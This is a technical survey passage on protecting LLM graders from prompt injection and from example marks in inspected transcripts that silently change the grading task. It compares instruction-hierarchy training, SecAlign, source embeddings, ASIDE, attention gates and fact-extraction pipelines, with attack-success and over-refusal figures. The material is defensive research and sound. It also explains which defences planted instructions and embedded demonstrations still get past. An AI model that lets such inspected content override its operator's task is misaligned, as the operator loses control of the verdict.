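In June, Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, extended the hierarchy to five levels. Level 0 holds the platform's rules, level 1 the developer's system prompt, level 2 settings for the individual user, level 3 the user's message, and level 4 data and tool outputs. In each conflict, the preferred answer follows the higher level i and the rejected answer follows the lower level j. The loss is

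−log σ(βm − δ), where δ = 0.3 · (j − i) · (4 − i).

The offset δ makes the required margin larger when the two levels are far apart or when the level under threat ranks high. To keep the model from refusing too much, about 2,000 more pairs contain harmless lower-level instructions that it should follow.

For a judge, the offset for a conflict between the instruction and the data depends on where the operator writes the instruction. The offset is 0.3 × 3 × 3 = 2.7 if the instruction is in the system prompt, but only 0.3 if it is in the user message.

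With weighted DPO, their Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model followed the higher level in 84 per cent of conflicts, averaged over all ten pairs of levels, compared with 81 per cent with standard DPO. Both versions also used segment embeddings to mark each token's level. The weighted version refused 5.7 per cent of harmless prompts, and the standard version refused 12.0 per cent. Each version was trained only once, so the 3-point difference in conflicts is uncertain. The untrained model's score of 25 per cent also makes the improvement look larger than it was, because that model had never seen the new level markers and left about half of the prompts unanswered. It scored 66 per cent when the same conflicts were in plain text.

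Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, used formal logic in April to handle ordinary disagreements, such as a system prompt that requires one output format and a user who wants another. Their software splits the prompt into single instructions, and a classifier looks for pairs that contradict each other. A solver then chooses which instructions to keep by maximising

Σ w_i z_i, with w_i = B^(K − A_i),

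where z_i is 1 if it keeps instruction i and 0 if it drops it. K is the number of levels, and A_i is 0 for system instructions, 1 for the user's and 2 for everything else. The solver may not keep both members of a contradictory pair. The constant B is large enough that a higher-ranking instruction always outweighs the lower-ranking ones, however many there are. The crossover formula lacks this property.

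To avoid running the solver every time, Yang and colleagues trained the model on pairs in which the accepted response follows the higher-ranking instruction and the rejected one follows the instruction it overrules. The main part of the loss is −log σ((s_w − s_l)/τ), where s_w and s_l are the average log probabilities per token of the accepted and rejected responses and τ is a constant. Further terms encourage logical consistency and limit how far the model drifts during training. Yang and colleagues report significantly better behaviour when instructions conflict and competitive performance when they agree. However, once the rule is in the weights, there is no guarantee that a higher-ranking item will prevail over many lower-ranking ones.

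The most recent method treats each instruction found in external data separately, because some of them are useful. A technical document may, for instance, state how to format a request. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, published in October, built three versions of each document, one with a useful instruction, one with a harmful instruction and one with both. They checked that removing the useful instruction changed the correct response and that removing the harmful one did not. The model first learned from written reasoning that identified and classified the instructions, and then from reinforcement learning with the reward

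R = Σ_useful J_k − w · Σ_harmful J_k + a bonus for correct format.

A second model sets J_k to 1 if the response follows instruction k and to 0 otherwise. The penalty has weight w. A model gets nothing from the first term if it always refuses, and it incurs the penalty if it always obeys.

| Qwen3-4B | Harmful instructions rejected | Useful instructions followed | Win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of usefulness |
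|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2% | 72.5% | 8.4% |
| SecAlign | 81.8% | 56.9% | 10.2% |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 91.2% | 89.5% | 28.9% |

SecAlign made the model safer but much less likely to follow useful instructions in a document, which is consistent with its goal of making the model ignore all instructions there. Some of the large gain in the last column may come from the reasoning examples, which were written by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. Putting harmful and useful instructions in the same document also mattered. When trained on harmful instructions alone, the model rejected 92.8 per cent of them but followed only 74.8 per cent of the useful ones.

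### Why these datasets may not cover demonstrations

A model could learn to ignore every planted instruction and still adopt the politeness rule from a teacher's "yes" beside a polite reply, because that "yes" is not an instruction. Wallace and colleagues describe only instructions in their training data. The main texts of the three 2026 papers also describe conflicts between instructions and include no worked examples that imply a different task.

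Up to a quarter of StruQ's samples and about a tenth of SecAlign's contain a made-up reply, which is the closest they come to a demonstration. The reply does pair an input with an output, but each of these samples has only one, and it answers the operator's own request, so it doesn't suggest a different rule.

Yang and colleagues' conflict detector would probably find nothing wrong with the tutor's transcript, because it compares instructions two at a time and no single mark contradicts "say whether the last reply is factually correct". The conflict appears only when the judge infers a rule from several marks together. Shi and colleagues have a category for text that provides information without directing anyone, and the marks would belong there. However, they plant only useful and harmful instructions in their training documents, so the reward never tests whether other text has changed the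 task. Their filter could be extended to check that the correct verdict stays the same when the marks change, which would be a version of the counterfactual test.

Training a model to ignore commands planted in data might still help it resist embedded demonstrations if it has learned that its task never comes from the data. The training would help much less if the model has only learned what planted commands look like.

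### Learning the wrong distinction

Wang et al. tested this on a version of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on instruction-hierarchy data. Its system prompts contained instructions to refuse certain requests. They then added a sentence that lifted the restriction, either in the user's message, where it had no authority, or in the system prompt, where it did. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2 per cent when it was in the system prompt. The original model refused 100 per cent and 74 per cent of the time, respectively. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to where the sentence appeared, but the model would still have scored almost perfectly on an ordinary test with attacks only in the user's message.

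The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless samples and used attacks only for evaluation, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them. A typical sample told the model to classify a question that it might otherwise have answered. The trained model resisted 90 per cent of attacks in one test set but only 33 per cent in each of two others. Its output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the system and user texts, so it was relying on the kind of task and ignoring which role each text had. Adding swapped samples to the training data raised the two lower scores to 96 and 72 per cent.

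The improved model had learned another shortcut, giving priority to text near the beginning of the prompt. In a yes-or-no test of whether a message contained a password, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent when general remarks came before the main instruction. Moving the instruction further from the start without adding meaningful text had a similar effect. An operator could cause the same failure in a judge by opening a rubric with a paragraph about the school.

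Bolliger and Jäger found signs of the same problem. When they trained a model on three levels instead of five, it still handled most conflicts involving platform rules, which are recognisable from their wording. But it chose correctly in only 51 per cent of conflicts between the developer's prompt and the settings for an individual user, which lack distinctive wording.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) re-evaluates separate classifiers that screen text for planted instructions, and it also shows that a familiar test can mislead. With false alarms held at 1 per cent, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of planted instructions on a benchmark that resembled its training data, but 2.1 per cent on another. Training on an attack's wording did not help when the surrounding text was new, as PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the attacks whose wording had been in its training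 data and 55.8 per cent of the others. Liu says these findings don't apply to StruQ and SecAlign, which do not work by recognising attacks, so the findings support the objection only by analogy.

Careful training data can remove some shortcuts. StruQ draws its planted and genuine instructions from the same collection, so a model can't tell them apart by wording. But the genuine instruction always comes first, so the model can still use position. Wallace et al. and SecAlign also report encouraging results on unfamiliar attacks. Wang et al. argue that the attacks in such tests still appear only in low-ranking text, so a model that had learned to spot suspicious wording would pass too.

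Shi and colleagues offer better evidence on whether models react to wording, because they tested 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. Their Qwen model handled 88.8 per cent correctly, compared with 93.2 per cent for the model without this training and 72.8 per cent for SecAlign. Their model seems to rely less on familiar phrases than SecAlign does, even though the harmful instructions in its training data began with stock phrases.

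Wang et al. prefer to strengthen the signal that separates the system's role from the user's. Models number the positions of their tokens, and they left a gap of up to 512 between the numbers for the system's text and the user's. On Llama, trained without the swapped samples, the gap raised resistance from 33 to 62 per cent in one test and from 33 to 37 per cent in another, but lowered it from 90 to 85 per cent in a third. The gap also reduced the effect of remarks before the main instruction. With the swapped samples included, accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96 to 97 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for standard fine-tuning.

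A shortcut does little harm if it works in every prompt the judge receives. An operator who always puts the criteria first could accept a judge that relies on position, but would have to retest it after any change to the template. Liu's results also suggest training on inputs in the judge's own format, with long transcripts and realistic marks, because resistance learned from short prompts may not carry over to them.

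### The same examples in two places

The training goal implies a paired dataset in which the same examples appear once in the task specification and once in the inspected content, with different correct answers. Both versions need the same instruction, or the model could use the instruction to tell them apart. The instruction "Say whether the last reply is factually correct" won't work, because examples in the operator's specification that grade replies on politeness would contradict it. A suitable instruction would ask whether the last reply is acceptable, and explain that "acceptable" means factually correct unless graded examples in the specification define it differently.

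With marks that follow politeness, the correct answers are then:

| Place of the marked replies | Last reply is polite but wrong | Last reply is curt but right |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | yes | no |
| Inspected transcript | no | yes |

Each row and each column has one "yes" and one "no", so a model can't infer the answer from the placement alone or the last reply alone. The examples have the same wording in both rows, so it can't use familiar phrasing as a cue either.

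The loss shows why pairing helps. Suppose a developer trains on one column with DPO, and let u be β times the change that training makes to the log odds of "yes". If training changes the model equally in both placements, the two losses add up to

−log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = log(2 + e^u + e^(−u)),

which is never less than log 4, its value before training starts. The model can reduce the loss only by responding differently to the two placements. Training only on the transcript row would lack this safeguard, because a model could do well there by ignoring all examples.

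The judge could still tell the placements apart by position, so the specification should sometimes come after the transcript, and its length and layout should vary. In some samples, the operator should tell the judge to grade by a guide inside the document, so that the judge learns to consider what the operator has authorized as well as where the text appears. Other samples should ask which rule the teacher used, with "politeness" as the answer. The developer should reserve some rules and layouts for testing.

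Wang et al.'s swapped samples come closest to such a dataset, but they move instructions, rather than demonstrations, between roles. None of the training studies described here includes a version that moves demonstrations, and it is unclear whether anyone else has built one.

### What the training would have to change

In the Bayesian account, training could reduce override by making b more negative, as preference training seemed to do in the OLMo comparison. It could also do so by lowering λ, the weight of each example in the transcript, or ρ, the probability that the examples bear on the judge's own task.

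As with λ and ρ earlier, transcripts of a single length aren't enough to distinguish these changes. For example, with the same invented values and a judge that treats all examples as relevant, training might lower the judge's probability of following politeness at 16 marks from 0.5 to 0.12. Any of the changes below would do that, but their results would differ greatly on a transcript with 100 marks.

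| What training changed | Probability of following politeness at 16 marks | At 100 marks |
|---|---|---|
| b, from −4 to −6 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| λ, from 1 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| ρ, from 1 to 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The offset in Bolliger and Jäger's loss does not solve this problem. It raises the target margin on the training prompts, but it does not determine how the margin changes as a transcript grows.

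The paired dataset would discourage a general change to b, because a stronger pull towards correctness would make the judge worse at learning politeness from the operator's examples. It would also discourage giving all examples less weight. It rewards a ρ near 1 for the specification and a low ρ for the transcript, but a lower λ for the transcript alone would work equally well on pairs with short transcripts. The training pairs should therefore include transcripts with hundreds of marks, and the test set should include even longer ones.

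## Changing the architecture to separate data from the task

Even a well-trained judge has to infer whose examples it is processing from tags, position and wording. The software that assembles the prompt already has this information, because it takes the operator's instructions from one place and the transcript from another. Several research groups have changed the network so that it receives the source of each token along with the token. Some designs also limit how much the network can draw on external text.

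### Measuring separation

Researchers usually test such designs with a benchmark from Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*. They treat a language model as a function g(s, d) of an instruction s, which it should carry out, and data d, which it should only process. They add a probe x, a short extra request, to one input or the other and compare the results:

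sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))].

D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ, and E averages over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that joins its two inputs end to end scores zero because it gives the same output whether the probe is in the instruction or the data.

Nobody can compare all possible outputs, so the SEP benchmark checks each output for a word that indicates the model answered the probe. In one item, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a remark about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is very likely to appear if the model answers the probe, and very unlikely otherwise. The utility score is the share of items in which the word appears when the probe is in the instruction. The separation score is the share of those items in which the word does not appear when the probe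 is in the data.

The SEP dataset has 9,160 items. With the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message, GPT-4 Turbo had a separation score of 20.8 per cent, and seven small open models averaged 37.5 per cent. Better prompting raised the open models' average to only 52.6 per cent. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 95.3 per cent, although GPT-4 had helped to write the items. Preference training raised the open models' average separation score to 95.5 per cent but lowered their average utility from 67.8 to 50.0.

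SEP's probes are requests, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model adopts a rule from examples. To measure that, an experimenter would use marked replies as the probe and compare Δ_spec with Δ_content. The scores also don't depend on what the model does with the data. A model that ignored its data would get a perfect separation score and could still have full utility, but it could not work as a judge.

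### Telling the network where each token came from

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second vector that depends only on the token's source:

input_m = E_token[x_m] + E_source[r_m].

Here x_m is the token at position m, and r_m is its source: system text, user text, data or the model's own output. The model learns the four source vectors during fine-tuning. A "yes" in the transcript then enters the network differently from a "yes" in the operator's examples, however far it is from the nearest role tag. The software assigns the source, so nobody can forge it by writing something in the document.

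Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 13B for three epochs on ordinary instruction data. The model with source vectors resisted 66 per cent of planted instructions, compared with 51 per cent for a model that had only reserved tokens between the parts of the prompt. The two models were about equally useful, with win rates of 72.1 and 72.7 per cent. When the training data also contained attacks, the model with source vectors resisted 90 per cent of attacks unlike those in training, and the model with only reserved tokens resisted 83 per cent.

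Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees instead of adding a vector. The rotation takes the coordinates in pairs:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

The dot product of a vector and its rotated version is −x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ + … = 0, so the vector for a word used as data is at right angles to the vector for the same word used in an instruction. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model has to learn what it means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction samples that contained no attacks. The ordinary models in the comparison had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was data and which was instructions. The table gives SEP scores for four of the models.

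| Model | Separation, ordinary | Separation, source vectors | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, ordinary | Utility, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Utility fell in the other two models, from 70.3 to 63.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0 to 25.3 per cent for Mistral 7B. Zverev and colleagues suspect that the Mistral result is due to a brittle measure, since the model did slightly better on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers.

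Source vectors did not improve separation here, and probes of Llama 3.1 8B suggest why. Under both designs, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the input. In later layers, its accuracy with source vectors fell to about the level of an ordinary model, while its accuracy with ASIDE stayed higher than with any other version. The rotation also affects behaviour. When Zverev and colleagues gave the tokens of a planted request unrotated embeddings, the ASIDE model carried out the request almost twice as often.

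The effect on a teacher's marks is harder to predict. A rotation preserves the angles between the vectors it rotates, so the polite replies have the same relation to the marks beside them as before. The judge can still infer the politeness rule, which is useful if the operator asks what rule the teacher followed. ASIDE gives the judge the information it needs to keep ρ low, but only training can make the judge use it, and ASIDE's training data did not include embedded examples that conflicted with an instruction.

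In December 2025, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning*, added source information through further computation. Their method first makes a summary of each segment of the prompt, using attention that cannot cross from one segment to another:

S = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V.

Q comes from learned vectors for the sources, K and V come from the token embeddings, and the mask M blocks attention between segments. A second attention step, without this mask, lets the summaries exchange information and produces a vector c_m for each token. The network then receives

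input_m = E_token[x_m] + E_source[r_m] + α c_m,

where α is learned. This adds 1.67 per cent to the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B and 3.9 per cent to its running time. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model for three epochs, once on ordinary data and once on data that included attacks.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Usefulness, ordinary data | Attacks succeeding, ordinary data | Attacks succeeding, data with attacks |
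|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved tokens only | 84.2% | 50.7% | 15.4% |
| With source vectors | 78.6% | 33.4% | 3.1% |
| Full method | 83.6% | 26.3% | 1.7% |

The source vectors account for much of the gain. On ordinary data, removing them from the full method raised attack success to 44.7 per cent, while removing the extra computation raised it only to 33.4 per cent. The extra computation mainly recovered the lost usefulness. A possible weakness is that c_m depends on the text's content as well as its source, so a long transcript might alter part of the signal meant to identify it.

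Source vectors alone helped in two of these papers but not in the third. They lowered usefulness by 5.6 points in Ma and colleagues' experiment but raised AlpacaEval scores in Zverev and colleagues'. The benefit seems to depend heavily on the training set-up. Neither paper compares ASIDE with context-aware hierarchical learning, so we can't say which separates data from the task better.

### Restricting attention

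A network can know the source of a passage and still attend to it freely. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, published in September, combine source vectors with a limit on attention. Before the attention weights are normalised, their design adds a number that depends on the sources of both tokens:

a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + B[r_i, r_j].

B starts at a large negative value, −δ, wherever a user or assistant token attends to untrusted text, and training then adjusts it. The starting value multiplies the attention weight by e^(−δ) before normalisation. The same B applies to every head in every layer.

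Zhang and colleagues report attack success near zero, with usefulness about equal to the original model's. But their training data labels only the planted passage as untrusted and treats the document around it as permitted. A school can't label the tutor's transcript this way without knowing which words are marks. If it labels the whole file as permitted, the marks can still influence the judge, but the judge can hardly read the reply if the whole file is untrusted. A school that stores the marks in a separate column could label them, but it could also just delete them.

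Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, published in October, let each attention head have its own limits. The weight that token i places on token j becomes proportional to

σ(g[c_i, c_j]) · exp(q_i · k_j / √d),

where c says whether a token is trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. The gate σ(g) lies between 0 and 1. Llama-3.3-70B needs only 46,080 of these learned numbers, and its other weights stay fixed. Shilov and colleagues trained the gates on the same kind of preference pairs as SecAlign. In gpt-oss-20b, most heads learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority learned to attend more.

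They also tested what happens to examples the operator supplies. The table shows gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on two sets of exam questions when the whole prompt is marked as trusted.

| Version of gpt-oss-20b | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, 5 examples | MMLU-Pro, no examples | MMLU-Pro, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 82.3% | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| Preference training | 82.8% | 54.4% | 71.6% | 59.4% |
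| ASIDE | 83.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| Attention gates | 83.2% | 80.0% | 72.3% | 67.2% |

A test without examples would have missed almost all of the damage. ASIDE rotates only data, and this prompt contained none, so ASIDE's loss must come from the fine-tuning. Shilov and colleagues suggest that retraining many weights on short, single-turn tasks teaches the model habits that fail on longer prompts. The examples didn't help even the ordinary model here, so the figures measure how much the examples disturb each version, not how well it learns a new rule from them. An operator who relies on graded examples would still have to measure Δ_spec.

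ASIDE models based on gpt-oss-20b also lost most of their ability to use tools, completing at most 10 per cent of the tasks on AgentDojo and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. Three of ASIDE's authors also worked on this study, so a careless adaptation is less likely to explain the result. Attention gates lowered Llama-3.3-70B's success on one agent benchmark from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent, although they slightly raised it on another.

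The gates also made gpt-oss-20b less likely to report planted instructions. When asked to summarise emails and point out any such instructions, the ordinary model flagged 11 per cent of them and the gated model 3 per cent. The gated model flagged 28 per cent when only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text were switched on. Role probes recognised tool text better in the gated model, so the drop in reporting does not mean that the model had stopped distinguishing where text came from. A judge with such gates might resist the teacher's rule but also be worse at telling the operator that the marks follow a rule.

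Like the discount λ, a gate has less effect as the transcript grows. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the instruction and to each mark. With 16 marks, 94 per cent of its attention goes to the marks. A gate of 0.1 reduces this to 1.6/2.6, or 62 per cent, but with 100 marks the share rises to 91 per cent. Only a gate of exactly zero would stop the share from growing with length, and σ(g) is always above zero.

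### The inseparability argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (June 2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that training can never perfectly separate instructions from data while both share the same representations. They consider a property called semantic-faithful control, which requires a model to make the same decision about whether to refuse, use a tool, route a request or write to memory for any two untrusted texts with the same meaning, however each is encoded. They argue from three premises that no mechanism inside such a network can guarantee this property.

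One premise is that untrusted text reaches the decision because the model attends to it at the position where it decides. This is true of every judge, since a judge that ignored the transcript could not assess it. But the words about two sixths reach the verdict in the same way as the teacher's marks, so the premise does not distinguish evidence from text that changes the task.

The next premise is that the network can't always tell the sources apart. Let P(z) and Q(z) be the probabilities of an internal representation z when the text is trusted and when it is untrusted. Their total variation distance is

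TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|,

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If both sources are equally common, the best guess is whichever source makes z more probable. That guess is wrong with probability

½ Σ min(P(z), Q(z)) = ½(1 − TV).

A TV of 0.9 therefore gives an error of 5 per cent, and a TV of 0.5 gives 25 per cent.

In an ordinary model, the token embeddings of data and instructions certainly overlap, because "yes" has the same vector wherever it appears. The judge, though, makes its decision from hidden states, which also reflect the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too, arguing that a model whose representations never overlapped could not process user text in the same space as instructions. ASIDE casts doubt on this argument, because its model remained useful even though a classifier could perfectly separate data from instructions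 at the input. A classifier that is wrong 2 per cent of the time implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.96, since the best possible classifier must do at least as well. No finite test can establish that the overlap is exactly zero, so the assumption may be strictly true but matter little in practice. Demonstrations could still override a judge that knew the source of all its text, because it can learn a rule from text that it has correctly identified as data.

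The remaining premise, that a message can take endlessly many forms and training can check only finitely many, is correct, and most of the argument depends on it. It would hold even if TV were 1. However, the last step of the proof goes from "training does not guarantee the same decision" to "the decisions differ", which does not follow. For example, a model that refuses every request also attends to untrusted text and has had only finite training, yet it treats all forms of a message alike. The premise shows only that passing any number of tests does not prove that the model will pass the next one.

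Pant and colleagues apply the property to different encodings of the same content, so it doesn't cover demonstrations. Marks for politeness and marks for correctness have different meanings, so the decision may depend on which ones the transcript contains. A judge could therefore satisfy the property perfectly and still adopt the teacher's rule every time. But the theorem leaves open what counts as the same meaning. An operator could define two transcripts as equivalent whenever they differ only in their marks, and add the verdict to the list of protected decisions. The property would then require Δ_content to be zero on every transcript, and the point about finite training would apply here too.

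### What the measurements support

To support the assumption about hidden states, Pant and colleagues compared 300 system prompts with 300 user messages in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They averaged the activations over each text and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions, between the two sets. The MMD was 0.61 at the input, peaked at 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at layer 31. They conclude that the two kinds of text overlap at every layer, and that the model loses some of its early separation by the layers that matter most for decisions.

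These figures don't establish an overlap, because MMD is not total variation (TV). With the type of kernel they used, two points one bandwidth apart have an MMD of √(2 − 2e^(−1/2)), or about 0.89. Yet the points do not overlap, so their TV is 1 and the best guess is never wrong. TV must be at least half the MMD, so the value at layer 31 implies a best possible error between zero and about 31 per cent.

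The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the source. The system prompts came from public collections and the user messages from a set of chats, so the two groups also differ in subject and style. A better measurement would place identical texts in both roles, as the training of role probes does, and report the error of the best classifier. Pant and colleagues' behavioural test is also inconclusive. Llama and Mistral both refused every harmful request, and the researchers acknowledge that the changes they saw in wording and length do not violate their property.

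### What a judge has to let through

The argument exempts three kinds of design: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that cannot carry untrusted text into the decision, and decisions made outside the model. Pant and colleagues also exempt source labels that no user can write and no layer can erase, and they give ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE breaks the premise of a shared embedding, but it rotates tokens only at the input, so later layers can undo the effect. Its separation scores of 64 to 81 per cent in the table above show that a design can avoid the proof and still not guarantee separation.

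A judge has a difficulty that an email assistant can often avoid. The assistant can refuse to let any email decide whether it sends money, but the transcript has to affect the judge's verdict. In the notation used earlier, x is the inspected content and C is the operator's context. Let T be the task the judge works out for itself. The operator wants a verdict of the form

f(T(C), x),

in which the content is evidence and only the operator's context sets the task. An override means that the judge has computed something closer to f(T(C, x), x). The aim is to block the influence of x on T while keeping its direct influence on f.

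Separate encoders keep data apart from the task only if little information can pass between them. Suppose one network reads the instruction, another reads the transcript, and the second passes a long vector to the first. That vector can encode that two sixths is wrong, but it can also encode the politeness rule.

It is hard to decide where to restrict attention. In the models discussed here, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so marks in a transcript that follows the instruction can't change the instruction's representation. The judge combines the two later, at the position where it writes its verdict. Blocking attention to the transcript there would also remove the evidence. Even a single phrase can be both evidence and a mark, since the tutor's "well done" is polite and also marks the student's answer as right.

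Gates for individual heads come closest to what is needed, because they could stop the function-vector heads from reading the transcript while other heads continue to read it. Training on planted instructions is unlikely to teach the gates that setting, but training on the paired dataset from the previous section might. The demonstrated rule could still partly influence the judge, since examples also act through other heads. None of the papers on these designs tests them on demonstrations inside a judged document.

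### Extracting facts before applying the rule

An operator can enforce f(T(C), x) directly by making the decision outside the model. Zverev and colleagues cite two systems that control the flow of instructions and data from outside a language model, and the same approach suits some judging tasks. The operator decides in advance which facts the verdict needs (three fields are enough for the polite tutor), a model extracts them, and an ordinary program applies the rule.

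| Field | Allowed values | Value for the last exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Sum the student had to do | Two fractions | 1/3 + 1/3 |
| Student's answer | One fraction | 2/6 |
| Did the tutor accept the answer? | Yes or no | Yes |

The program calculates that the sum is 2/3 and finds that 2/6 is different. The tutor accepted a wrong answer, so the verdict is "no". The program never receives the teacher's marks and has no field for politeness, so no number of marks could change its rule.

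They could still change the facts, because the model that fills in the fields reads the transcript. The third field is most at risk, since it takes a "yes" or "no" and the transcript is full of them. In Camassa and Shiller's follow-up, one-word labels were also fragile in two of the three models. If the extractor follows the teacher's rule, it will enter "yes" for any polite reply. That happens to be the right value for the two sixths, so they would not reveal the error.

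Now suppose the tutor kindly explains that the answer is not quite right and that the sum is two thirds. The third field should be "no", but the misled extractor enters "yes". The program then treats the tutor as having accepted a wrong answer and gives the verdict "no" to a reply that is both polite and correct. The teacher's rule would have given "yes", so the marks have moved the verdict away from the rule behind them, and Δ is negative. An experimenter who looked only for verdicts that match the marks would miss this, so the counterfactual test should cover each field as well as the verdict.

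The operator can make extraction safer by giving the model only the last exchange, without the marks, when the file format allows it. Software can also check that the recorded fractions appear in that exchange. Whether the tutor accepted the answer is harder to check, though the operator could require the model to quote the words that show it.

This arrangement also lets the operator measure the remaining risk. If the extractor gives repeatable answers, the verdict can change only when at least one field does. Suppose a test finds that changing the marks alters the three fields in at most 1, 1 and 3 per cent of transcripts. Changing the marks can then alter the verdict in at most 5 per cent. This limit applies only to transcripts like those in the test, but the operator can use the rates for each field to decide which one to repair.

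The main thing lost in extraction is context. Suppose a student takes one slice from each of two pizzas, each cut into three slices, and the question asks what share of all the slices the student took. The correct answer is 2/6, but if the extractor records the problem as 1/3 + 1/3, the program will reject that answer. A judge that reads the whole conversation might interpret the question correctly. The three fields also don't show when a tutor accepts a correct answer but gives a false reason for it.

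Adding more fields would recover some of the lost information, but a free-text field could carry the marks, or the rule behind them, into the next step if a language model reads it. The operator may also be unable to list the facts relevant to a criterion such as whether an explanation is clear.

The operator can still use graded examples. A second language model could replace the program and receive those examples as completed records, each with its verdict. It would learn the rule from them and apply it to the new record without seeing the transcript. In the school's case, the model could learn from the school's own examples of acceptable replies, and the teacher's marks could affect its verdict only by causing errors in the fields.
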